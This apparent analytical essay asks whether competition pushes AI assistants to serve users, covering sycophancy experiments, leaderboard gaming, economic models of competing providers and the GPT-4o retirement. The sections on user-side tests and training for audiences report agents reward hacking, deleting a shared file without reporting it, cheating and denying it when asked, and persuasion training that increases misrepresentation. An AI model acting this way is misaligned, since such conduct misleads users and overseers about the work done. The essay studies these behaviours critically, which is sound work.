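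Participants mostly didn't recognize the flattery. They often called the model that took their side "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a preprint with the same title, covering the first and third experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whether or not the model had flattered them. Someone who praises a flattering reply for being unbiased seems to want an unbiased reply and mistakenly believes they got one. This differs from the case of someone who complains about a friend and only wants sympathy, who may endorse a sympathetic reply on reflection.

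Participants in the second experiment trusted a reply less when they were told that an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it influenced them just as much. A warm tone didn't significantly change how much they felt in the right, so users can't protect themselves by watching for gushing language.

The experiments compared flattery only with disapproval, not with a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Part of the preference may therefore be a dislike of being criticized by a machine. In the third experiment, the model took a side regardless of who was at fault, so some of the flattered participants were presumably in the right. The results show that people believe a favorable verdict and like whoever delivers it, but not how many were misled. The experiments also relied on participants' stated intention to return, recorded right after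 a single conversation.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how common such flattery was. Across 11 models tested in 2025, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time. These models are old now, and OpenAI has since reported less sycophancy, so current rates may be much lower. The result suggests that in 2025, users who asked a rival assistant for a second opinion would often have been flattered again.

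Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The experiments only partly support this, because participants could not read reviews, try a competing product or wait to see how things turned out. Outside an experiment, users can share their experiences, as they did in April 2025, though that removed only the most obvious flattery.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

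This would matter less if people mainly used AI for work they could check. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) analyses data OpenAI released in October 2026, based on an automatic classification of a million consumer requests a month. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the work-related share of requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and the share for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.

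"Practical guidance", which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and questions about health and fitness, has been the largest category of ChatGPT use since March 2025. It became the largest mainly because writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4%, while its own share rose only from 26.1% to 28.1%. The number of requests for guidance has grown far more than the share because ChatGPT has several times as many users as in 2024.

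Consumer use has clearly moved away from work and, more modestly, toward advice. The data somewhat overstate the move away from work, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI says the data therefore probably underrepresent business and technical use. Some of the programmers missing from the data will have moved to a better tool. Practical guidance also mixes advice that is hard to judge with advice anyone can check, such as a tip for fixing a dripping tap.

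*Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) found that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of work requests in the United States within a year, and that decisions were the largest category, at 21.6%. The quality of advice on a decision is hard to judge even afterward, because the person never sees how the other option would have turned out.

### Rankings by popular vote

Someone who can't judge an assistant might consult a ranking. The best known is LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, which OpenAI's chief executive wanted the company to top during the "code red" of December 2025. Visitors to the site choose between two answers, and the site converts their votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means visitors prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 64% of the time.

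This voting has advantages over advertising. Voters don't know which company they are voting for, and they ask whatever they like, so a model can't simply memorize the questions. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes both strengths but warns that companies can fit their models to the format and topics popular on the site.

Pooling votes helps only if voters are better than chance. Suppose each voter has a 55% chance of picking the more accurate of two medical answers. A majority of a thousand independent voters will then be right more than 99% of the time. But if the less accurate answer is slightly more pleasant to read, and this lowers each voter's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong more than 99% of the time. Adding votes cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. Crowd voting is therefore a good way to find out which answers people like, but a poor way to find out which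 are better in ways they can't see.

Companies also found ways to raise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that the site let a small group of preferred companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. Picking the best of several scores raises the result by chance alone, just as one die averages 3.5 but the highest of ten averages about 5.8. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by around 100 points. Its experiments on the real site confirmed that submitting several versions could bring an advantage even when they were identical or nearly identical.

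Private testing isn't necessarily deceptive. Companies routinely try out several versions of a product, and users benefit if the one released is actually better. LM Arena defended the practice as a way to learn which version people prefer. The ranking is misleading when part of the winning score is due to luck, when rivals get fewer tries, or when the company releases something other than what it tested.

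In April 2025, Meta advertised its new open model, Llama 4 Maverick, with a score that put it second on LM Arena. But the score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and didn't release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private versions that Meta had tested before the launch. Developers who downloaded the public model quickly noticed that it behaved differently from the experimental one, which gave long answers full of emojis. LM Arena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests so that people could see for themselves, and changed its rules. When it tested the public version, the model ranked around 32nd.

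The market corrected the discrepancy between the ranked model and the one Meta released within about a week, because developers could run the released model and compare. If Meta had released the version it tuned for votes, there would have been no discrepancy to find, and the ranking would have been accurate as a measure of what voters preferred.

Some things have improved since then. LM Arena now adjusts its scores for length and formatting, so a model gains less from writing long answers with many headings. Adjusting for flattery is harder, since flattery can be brief and plainly formatted. Buyers also have more alternatives to popular votes. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Epoch AI was starting an initiative to audit benchmarks.

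### Tests of what users can't see

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, can satisfy the measure a user judges them by without properly doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, and it is particularly hard for users to detect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. The user would have seen that there was more space.

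This example comes from tests by the security startup Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its results in December 2026. Its cheating test puts agents through 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company publishes every result but keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data.

AI systems differ widely in how often they cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. However, Gray Swan's own page gives a rate of only 8.0% for Google's more recent Gemini 4 Neon.

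These numbers give both sides some support. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the top seven places, sell a great deal to programmers and businesses. Those customers inspect agents' work more closely than most and may have pushed both companies to reduce cheating. But the companies also had their own reasons to reduce it, since a model that cheats in training causes problems for the people training it. And models that cheat in more than half of such runs are still on sale, which would be surprising if cheating reliably reduced demand. Until December, customers had little independent information about how often competing agents cheated, because most public safety data come from the developers. It is too early to know whether the worst models will now improve or lose customers, which would be a fair test of the remedy.

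Expert tests can also miss problems. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on cheating by five leading models in cybersecurity tasks. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore no substitute for inspecting its work. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its figures as lower bounds because this monitor may have missed some cases. Agents can also cheat on the tests meant to measure their quality. NIST, the US standards agency, found agents solving benchmark tasks with information they weren't meant to have, such as details of the answer. A buyer who relied on those scores would overestimate what the agent could do on a new problem.

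Testing for cheating is possible in principle, because an expert with the full record can establish that the agent deleted the file. Advice about a quarrel with a sister leaves no such record. Cheng and colleagues measured flattery against the majority opinion of a Reddit forum, which they acknowledge may reflect the norms of a particular group, though they got similar results with other human judges. An auditor could use their method to show that one assistant sides with its users far more often than people do, and a buyer could reasonably act on that, but the auditor couldn't tell a particular user whether to apologize to her sister.

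## Whether competition makes self-interested providers serve users

Even if users could judge AI assistants perfectly, competition would help them only if it rewarded the provider that serves them better, and it may not. If every company has a reason to prolong conversations, even a user who recognizes this may have no better alternative. How much competition helps depends on how the companies' interests differ from the user's and from one another's.

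### When providers' biases cancel out

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that self-interested companies can serve a user as well as a company devoted entirely to that user would, as long as their interests conflict in the right way. In one of their examples, a doctor consults medical AI models that drug companies make or sponsor. Each company wants patients to do well, all else being equal, but also wants to sell its own drugs.

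In the mathematical model, a user has to choose an action without knowing some fact that determines which action is best. For example, a doctor has to choose a drug without knowing what is wrong with the patient. The AI models have information about this fact, and each provider cares which action the user takes. Every provider commits to an AI model, which here means a rule for how to respond in any conversation. This represents training and releasing a model, which a company can't cheaply redo. The user then observes how the AI models behave, questions them, works out what their answers imply, and acts. Collina and colleagues study the *Nash equilibria*, the outcomes in which no provider could do better by releasing a different AI model while its rivals kept theirs. They compare how well the user does in these outcomes with how well the user would do with a single provider that shared all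 of the user's aims.

Their central assumption is the *market alignment condition*. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁(a, y), U₂(a, y) and so on be its value to each of k providers. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to one, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts:

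−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

Some weighted mix of the providers' aims, plus a constant, is always within a small error ε of the user's aims, even if no single provider's aims are close to them.

To see how this can happen, take two companies, A and B, with one drug each and some made-up numbers. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 4. Each company shares these values but gains an extra 8 when the doctor prescribes its own drug. For a patient who needs drug A:

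| Doctor prescribes | Value to doctor | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Drug B | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Company B would rather this patient got the wrong drug, because it values that outcome at 12 and the right drug at 10. But the average of the two companies' values is always the doctor's value plus 4, because exactly one of them makes the sale. The same is true for patients who need drug B. The condition therefore holds exactly, with weights of one half each and c = −4.

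Suppose half the patients need each drug, and each company's AI model always praises its maker's product. The doctor learns nothing, prescribes at random and averages 7, while each company averages 11. If either company released an honest model, the doctor would follow it and average 10, and each company would average 14, so both have reason to switch. If the doctor instead prescribed drug A to everyone out of habit, company A would average 15 and have no reason to change. But company B would average 7, and could raise that to 14 by releasing an honest model.

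The general proof is similar. An honest model would lead the doctor to the same prescriptions whichever company released it. In equilibrium no company would gain by releasing one, so doing so wouldn't raise the weighted average of the companies' values. Since that average follows the doctor's own value to within ε, she would gain at most 2ε from an honest model.

### What the theorems promise

Collina and colleagues prove versions of this guarantee for users who behave in different ways. One version covers a user who consults every AI model and draws exactly the right conclusions. If a provider serving only her interests could teach her the best action, then in every equilibrium she gets within 2ε of what that provider would have achieved. On a scale from 0 to 1, with an ε of 0.05, she would fall short by at most 0.1.

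The guarantee also holds when the user makes some mistakes. Suppose she honestly tells the AI models what she thinks of each option and usually picks one that looks better. She still does nearly as well as possible, minus what she loses through her mistakes and through whatever the conversation fails to convey. This result requires her information and the models' to overlap, as when both have imperfect readings of the same symptom. It doesn't cover information that is worthless until combined, like the two halves of a password.

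A user may also try every AI model and then rely on only one, as an employer might sign with one AI company after a trial period. She again gets within 2ε of what a devoted provider would achieve, and this result needs no assumptions about what each party knows. This is probably the theorem closest to how people and companies choose assistants.

Providers with opposite biases are sure to serve the user fully only if they also respond to each other. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from an AI that favors conviction and one that favors acquittal, and their aims add up exactly to the judge's. If each provider designs its AI as though the other didn't exist, the judge averages about 1.67 points out of a possible 2. She is sure of the full 2 only when each provider takes the other into account.

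### Testing the condition on films, ethics and opinions

Collina and colleagues also tested whether a mix of AI models can match people better than any one of them. The clearest test used film ratings from MovieLens. Each film's average human rating represented the user's aims, and one AI model given 100 differently worded prompts represented the providers. The best weighted mix had about 71% less squared error than the best single prompt. The improvement depended on the weights, since weighting all 100 equally did worse than the best single prompt.

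On ETHICS, a set of moral scenarios, the best mix reduced the error by about 52%. However, the "human" in this test was an AI model prompted to judge like an ordinary person. The last test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to survey questions from Americans and from nine AI models. A weighted mix generally came closer to a person's answers than any single model did.

In small simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicts and often better. Much of the benefit came from adding a second provider, which significantly improved the user's outcome in most cases.

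So a mix of imperfect AI models could plausibly match people better than any single model, but the tests are much weaker evidence about companies. The condition concerns what providers want users to do, and a model's assessment of a film doesn't show what its maker stands to gain. The tests also measured average error, while the condition limits the largest error. And although errors from 100 reworded prompts partly cancel out, five companies that make money in the same way may all err in the same direction.

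### A bias that every provider shares

The drug companies' biases cancel only because one company's sale is the other's loss. Suppose a patient needs rest, which is worth 10 to the doctor, while either drug is worth 7. Each company values its own drug at 15, its rival's at 7 and rest at 10. Averaged across the companies, either drug is worth 11 and rest is worth 10, so the biases no longer cancel. If both AI models recommend drugs and the doctor prescribes each company's equally often, each company averages 11. Neither gains by telling her that the patient needs only rest, because rest is worth 10 to each company.

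Engagement could have the same effect among AI companies. Collina and colleagues don't work through this case, so the following algebra is only an illustration. Suppose each provider values the user's utility, u, plus some positive multiple of engagement, e:

Uᵢ = u + bᵢe, where every bᵢ is greater than zero

Any mix with weights that add up to one is then:

w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ = u + (w₁b₁ + … + wₖbₖ)e

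The sum in brackets is a weighted average of positive numbers, so it can't be smaller than the smallest b, and no choice of weights removes the engagement term. The constant c can't remove it either, because engagement varies with what the user does. Adding more companies doesn't change this if they gain from engagement too.

If engagement varies between 0 and 1, independently of the user's utility, and the smallest b is 0.4, the best constant leaves an ε of 0.2. The theorems then guarantee only that the user loses at most 0.4 out of a possible 1.

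The condition could hold again if some provider wanted less engagement. Extra messages cost a subscription company money, so its b might be negative. If its b were −0.4 and an advertising-funded rival's were 0.4, the two would cancel out if weighted equally. Variety in how AI companies earn money may therefore matter more than the number of companies.

Users can do badly when the condition fails, but they won't necessarily. Suppose each of two companies can make its assistant either brief or long-winded. The brief version gives the user 8 units of value and produces 2 units of engagement, while the long-winded one gives 5 and produces 9. If the companies care equally about user value and engagement, the brief version is worth 10 to them and the long-winded one 14. Once both have released the long-winded version, neither wants to change, because a company that switched would attract the user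 but see its payoff fall from 14 to 10.

This result depends on an unusual assumption by Collina and colleagues that providers gain from what the user does, whichever AI model the user consults. The assumption fits drug companies, which profit from a prescription no matter whose AI suggested it. But an AI company earns little from conversations with a rival's assistant. If two companies split the users evenly and each counts only its own, the long-winded version brings each of them 7. A company that switched to the brief version and won over everyone would get 10, so it would switch. Competition for customers can therefore remove a bias that all companies share, a benefit of the market that the theorems leave out.

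But with these numbers, the company that improves its assistant comes out ahead only if it wins more than 40% of its rival's users. If it won 30%, it would get 6.5 instead of 7. And if both companies started with the brief version, either could profit from stretching out its answers if fewer than about 29% of its users left. Users might stay because they can't tell which assistant serves them better, or because switching is too difficult or expensive.

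### What the user has to know

Collina and colleagues assume a very capable user. She knows her own utility, knows how each AI model behaves, and draws the statistically correct conclusion from every answer, allowing for what the model's provider wants her to do. If she picks only one model, she correctly works out which one will serve her best.

The statistics student who wants hints in the morning and finished answers at night doesn't have a single utility function. If she chooses her assistant at night, competition will serve the aims she has then. The proof also relies on users moving to the provider that is actually better for them. If users prefer flattering replies, as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments did, a provider that switches to candid answers loses them, and the proof no longer works.

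The theory also assumes that companies reach an equilibrium of a very complicated game, though equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings. It assumes, too, that they keep the AI models they released, but OpenAI has replaced a version of ChatGPT within days. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is "highly stylized" and hope to find guarantees that don't rely on such implausible behaviour. They suggest that AI agents that change over time may need a theory in which providers can't commit in advance.

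### One model for many users

The theorems also assume that all users want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and finds that the outcome depends on whether companies can give different users different AI models.

A version of the paper's main example has two companies and two users. Each user can pick one of 200 investments, only one of which is good, or do nothing. The good investment is worth 1 to a user, doing nothing is worth 0.01, and a blind guess is worth 0.005 on average. Both companies know which investment is good. The first company gains 1 if the first user picks it, but 3 if the second user does nothing. The second company's gains are the same with the users swapped.

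If each company must release one AI model for everyone, it can't inform one user without informing the other. A company that revealed the answer would get a payoff of 1. If neither reveals it, both users do nothing and each company gets 3. So neither company reveals the answer, and each user gets 0.01 instead of 1, even though each user has a company that wants them to be informed.

With personalized models, the first company can tell only the first user, while the second company tells the second user. Each user then gets 1. Each company gets 1 instead of 3, but neither can do better by keeping quiet. Collina and colleagues compare this to a known result that competing firms drive one another's prices down when they can charge each customer a different price.

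More generally, they prove that personalization protects every user under a many-user version of the market alignment condition. Each company's aims must divide into separate parts, one for each user, and some mix of the companies' parts for each user must come close to that user's own aims. Existing users stay protected even if a new user arrives whose aims don't fit the condition. When companies offer one model to everyone, a single newcomer can ruin the outcome for existing users.

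One model for everyone can still work under a stricter condition, in which each company gains only when some of its users do. It helps if the model can reveal all its information, since this is best for every user. When Collina and colleagues checked both conditions against opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as the users, the errors were about 40% larger for the stricter condition.

These are good reasons to want AI assistants that adapt to the individual, but the proofs again assume that users evaluate their own assistants correctly. Real users partly rely on one another to judge their assistants, as they did when screenshots exposed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Under full personalization, each user would see only their own version, so someone else's screenshot would be weaker evidence about it. Personalization also doesn't remove a bias that all the companies share. If they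 all gain from keeping users talking, each company can learn how to do that for each user.

### Which customers companies compete for

More choice can make users worse off on average, even when each user picks the best product available. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms, such as design apps, that choose which developer's AI model to offer. It measures a platform's payoff as its share of users multiplied by the quality those users get.

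In one example, two platforms choose between two AI models and compete for two equally large groups of users. The first model scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, and the second scores 0.85 with group A and 0.80 with group B. One platform offers the first model and attracts group A, and the other offers the second and attracts group B, so the average score across users is 0.85. When a third model becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84.

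A third model would have this effect if, for instance, it scored 0.92 with group A and 0.76 with group B. The platform serving group A would adopt it because it is slightly better for that group. The other platform could keep its current model and have group B to itself, for a payoff of 0.40 (half of 0.80). But adopting the new model would give it half of all users at an average quality of 0.84, for a payoff of 0.42, so it would abandon the model that suited group B best.

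The loss is small, and the example shows only that it can happen. When Wei and colleagues experimented with image generators and six groups of simulated users, adding platforms did improve quality for users, but never to the best possible level. Adding a model that closely resembled the market leader mostly made the platforms more alike.

The economist Michael Spence identified another reason companies may not give customers the quality they value. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), he showed that for a given number of customers, a company sets quality to suit the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy, whereas the total benefit to customers depends on how much the average customer values quality.

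Suppose an AI company has 1,000 subscribers and wants to keep them all. Of these, 800 are loyal and would stay even if the price rose by several dollars, while 200 are close to leaving. Checking every citation would cost the company $3 a month per subscriber. This feature is worth $5 a month to each loyal subscriber but only $1 to each of the others, so the company can raise its price by only $1 without losing anyone. It would spend $3,000 a month to collect an extra $1,000, so it doesn't offer the feature, even though subscribers as a group value it at $4,200 a month.

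The company can also profit from adding a feature that costs more than it is worth to subscribers. If a livelier personality costs $3 per subscriber each month and is worth $4 to the subscribers who might leave but only $1 to the loyal ones, the company can add it and charge everyone $4 more. It then makes an extra $1,000 a month from a feature that costs $3,000 and is worth only $1,600.

Spence analysed a monopolist. Competition may reduce the problem, because when more customers have a reason to consider leaving, the company has to please them too. But rivals also compete hardest for people who might switch, who may want different things from those who stay. The same applies to a company trying to grow a free product. For example, OpenAI's 2025 goal of 5% more daily users depended on people who weren't already using ChatGPT every day.

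### Training a model to win over an audience

The user in Collina and colleagues' theory discounts what each provider tells her according to what it wants her to do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an AI model has to please an audience that simply picks the message it likes better. (Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.)

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about the news. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. The model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and each chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that the majority preferred.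 In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They instructed the models throughout to stay faithful to the source.

The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model's message to one from the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

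| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Problem messages before | Problem messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Training made the messages more popular in all six cases and less truthful in five. One trained model advertised a Garmin watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The election speeches also became more populist, with more talk of enemies attacking the Constitution.

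These figures are less dramatic than those in El and Zou's summary, which reports the harms as percentage increases. For sales and elections, the summary also pairs the gain from one training method with the harm from another. For example, it lists a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the method that produced that gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%.

Because problem messages were rare at the start, large percentage increases can represent very few messages. The 40% rise in Qwen's misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% while its win rate barely changed, so the extra false claims evidently weren't winning over many customers. The near-tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media is a larger change, at about 32 extra posts. But Llama, which had the most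 disinformation at the start, became more accurate on the same task. The check for disinformation was also crude, since it counted any number that didn't appear in the source as disinformation.

The simulated audience is another weakness. It included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Again, the trained models became more popular, and misrepresentation and populism increased. But on average, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

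El and Zou checked one result with real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and there were only 49 pairs of descriptions, so the result is less certain than it looks. El and Zou also didn't test whether participants preferred the false descriptions, only whether they preferred the trained model's.

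Real buyers can also find out that a case isn't silicone, return it and leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize fabrication. Nobody in the experiment could do this, so the experiment mainly tests competition over claims that the audience can't check. OpenAI similarly trains on the answers users prefer, but these are real users, who can check only some of the answers.

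El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini in the same way through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI's system accepted the sales and social media tasks but rejected the election task as unsafe, because the company had a rule against selling a more persuasive campaign writer.

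## Leaving, complaining and boycotting

Competition rewards the better AI assistant only if users of the worse one do something about it. In the example of two long-winded assistants, the company that improved its product came out ahead only if it won more than 40% of its rival's users. Users who stay can complain, and twice in 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT within days of an outcry.

The economist Albert Hirschman named these two responses *exit* and *voice* in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving for a rival, and voice means trying to get the product changed, for example by complaining or protesting. When customers leave, the company loses money but doesn't learn why. Customers who complain can explain exactly what went wrong, but this takes effort, and the company may ignore them.

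Hirschman argued that when customers can easily leave ("exit"), complaints ("voice") can become less effective. His main example was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed bad for years despite competition from trucks. The shippers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to press for improvement, switched to trucks. The lost revenue put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its deficits.

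Suppose 1,000 people use an AI product for legal research, and 30 of them check its citations and find that some are invented. If leaving is hard, the 30 write to the company and post examples online. But they may leave without saying why if it takes only five minutes. The company then sees just a 3% drop in users, and the other 970 continue to trust the citations.

Leaving also achieves little when competing products share a flaw. If the flaw drives 200 users a month from each of two assistants to the other, neither company loses users overall, so the switching gives neither a reason to fix it.

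A company can safely ignore complaints from people who have nowhere else to go. Complaining works best when demanding customers stay long enough to complain but might eventually leave. Hirschman thought loyalty to a product could keep them that long.

### What it costs to leave

Signing up for another AI assistant takes a minute, so most of a user's *switching cost* is what they would lose by leaving the old one. It may remember their allergies, their children's names and how they like a report laid out. They have learned which instructions it follows well and where it tends to go wrong. A business may have built software and staff training around one provider's model, and would have to retest everything with another.

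Switching costs let a company keep users even when its product is somewhat worse than a rival's. If a user values the time and trouble of switching at $60 and expects to use an assistant for another year, switching is worthwhile only if the rival is worth over $5 a month more to them.

New users have no such ties, so companies have to compete for them. As long as everyone gets the same model, that competition also protects long-standing users, because the company can't neglect them without putting off newcomers. An assistant that adapts to each user weakens that protection.

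There is little evidence on loyalty. MediaPost's September 2026 commentary *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* reports that many consumers have begun to settle into routines with a preferred chatbot. This may be because they have found one that suits them or because they have stopped looking for alternatives.

The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports that 60% of US workers rerun the same prompt in several tools because the first output wasn't good enough. The survey appears on the website of Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, so the figure deserves some caution. People who do this can leave a product for a single question with almost no effort. But the first company may see only that the conversation ended, which also happens when an answer was good.

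Being able to move one's data should make leaving easier. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), in a review of earlier research, cites Engels's 2016 argument that people who can't take their data with them are locked in and lose bargaining power when a service changes. Engels added that the effect of portable data on competition depends on market structure. ChatGPT users can download their past conversations, and a rival's assistant could read the file and pick up details such as a user's allergies and children's names. But it would still answer in its own manner, and some users care most about how an assistant answers.

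### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, by Wu's count. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and restored it for paying customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used the model before deciding when to retire it.

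In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 27% described a personal attachment to it. Lai used Hirschman's terms to explain why these users protested instead of leaving. ChatGPT was central to their work or study, and many felt that their companion existed only in GPT-4o ("Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote). No rival could offer them the same companion, which left complaining as their only option.

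This explanation is plausible, but the posts came from only 381 accounts. People who quietly moved to another assistant had little reason to post under a hashtag about keeping GPT-4o, so the sample can't show how many of them there were.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. But ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports 250.5 million daily users on mobile devices alone, and 0.1% of that would be about 250,000 people.

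The percentage also understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that free users couldn't. Only about one in eighteen weekly users had a consumer subscription at the time, so if OpenAI's figure covers all users, it represents roughly 2% of subscribers. OpenAI had also made GPT-4o harder to use. From September 2025, according to Wu, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. So the usage that Altman promised to watch depended partly on OpenAI's own decisions.

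Even 2% is a small group, but its members wanted the model badly. Markets usually serve such groups well because their members can pay more for what they want. A flat subscription makes this harder, since someone who would have paid $200 a month for GPT-4o and someone who selected it out of habit each counted as one user. If 250,000 people had each paid an extra $40 a month, OpenAI would have earned $10 million a month from keeping the model.

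Money may not have been the main issue, though, since OpenAI also had doubts about GPT-4o's safety. The company had withdrawn one version in April 2025 for flattering users, and it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model", meaning that its behaviour was too far from what it should be, and hoped it would die soon.

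This makes the protest hard to interpret as evidence of what users value. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the design that worried OpenAI made the protest stronger. But some users said that GPT-4o had helped them through depression, and a psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Some GPT-4o users would probably endorse their attachment on reflection and others wouldn't, but the posts and usage figures don't show who belongs to which group.

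The protest also affected people who never joined it. OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got more personality and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. So a small group influenced the assistant that hundreds of millions of people use, and achieved more by complaining than it could have by cancelling. However, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that GPT-5.2 also had additional guardrails to discourage the kind of relationships people had formed with GPT-4o.

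While GPT-4o was still the default, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued in *The case for regulating AI companions* that a large AI company selling to the public "simply can't avoid" drifting toward flattery, because flattery appeals to a mass audience. GPT-4o's retirement is evidence against the strong form of this prediction, because OpenAI withdrew the model even though its most devoted customers were begging to keep it. However, most customers had moved on by then, and OpenAI retired the model only once it had a warmer replacement.

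### Values that a purchase hardly registers

Some of what people care about has little to do with how well a product serves them. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), the philosopher Mark Sagoff distinguished between what people want as consumers and what they judge right as citizens. He had asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few had visited the valley or expected to, and many would have gone to the resort, but nearly all thought building it would be wrong.

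Sagoff didn't think the students were confused, because they wanted to ski as consumers but held a view as citizens about what the country should do with its wilderness. He thought people should judge that view by the reasons for it, not by how much its holders would pay. Similarly, someone might use an AI image generator to make birthday cards and also vote for a law requiring the generator's maker to pay artists.

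People do pay for their principles, as when they buy free-range eggs. But a user who gives up the best assistant on principle has to use a worse one or none, and has very little influence on the company. A law applies to everyone at once, so a person can sensibly vote for a rule that they wouldn't follow alone.

Markets also leave out *externalities*, which are costs or benefits to people who aren't part of a transaction. Suppose an AI tool writes sales emails that are worth $5 to the sender and waste $8 of other people's time. The sender will buy the tool at any price below $5, and stronger competition will make it cheaper and more effective, which increases the waste. The recipients aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere.

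Markets weight people's wants by their ability to pay. An AI company with time for one project might choose between a contract-checking tool for 50 law firms that would each pay $2,000 a month and a health assistant in a language whose million speakers could each pay five cents a month. The first would bring in $100,000 a month and the second $50,000. The company has a reason to build the first even if the second would do far more good.

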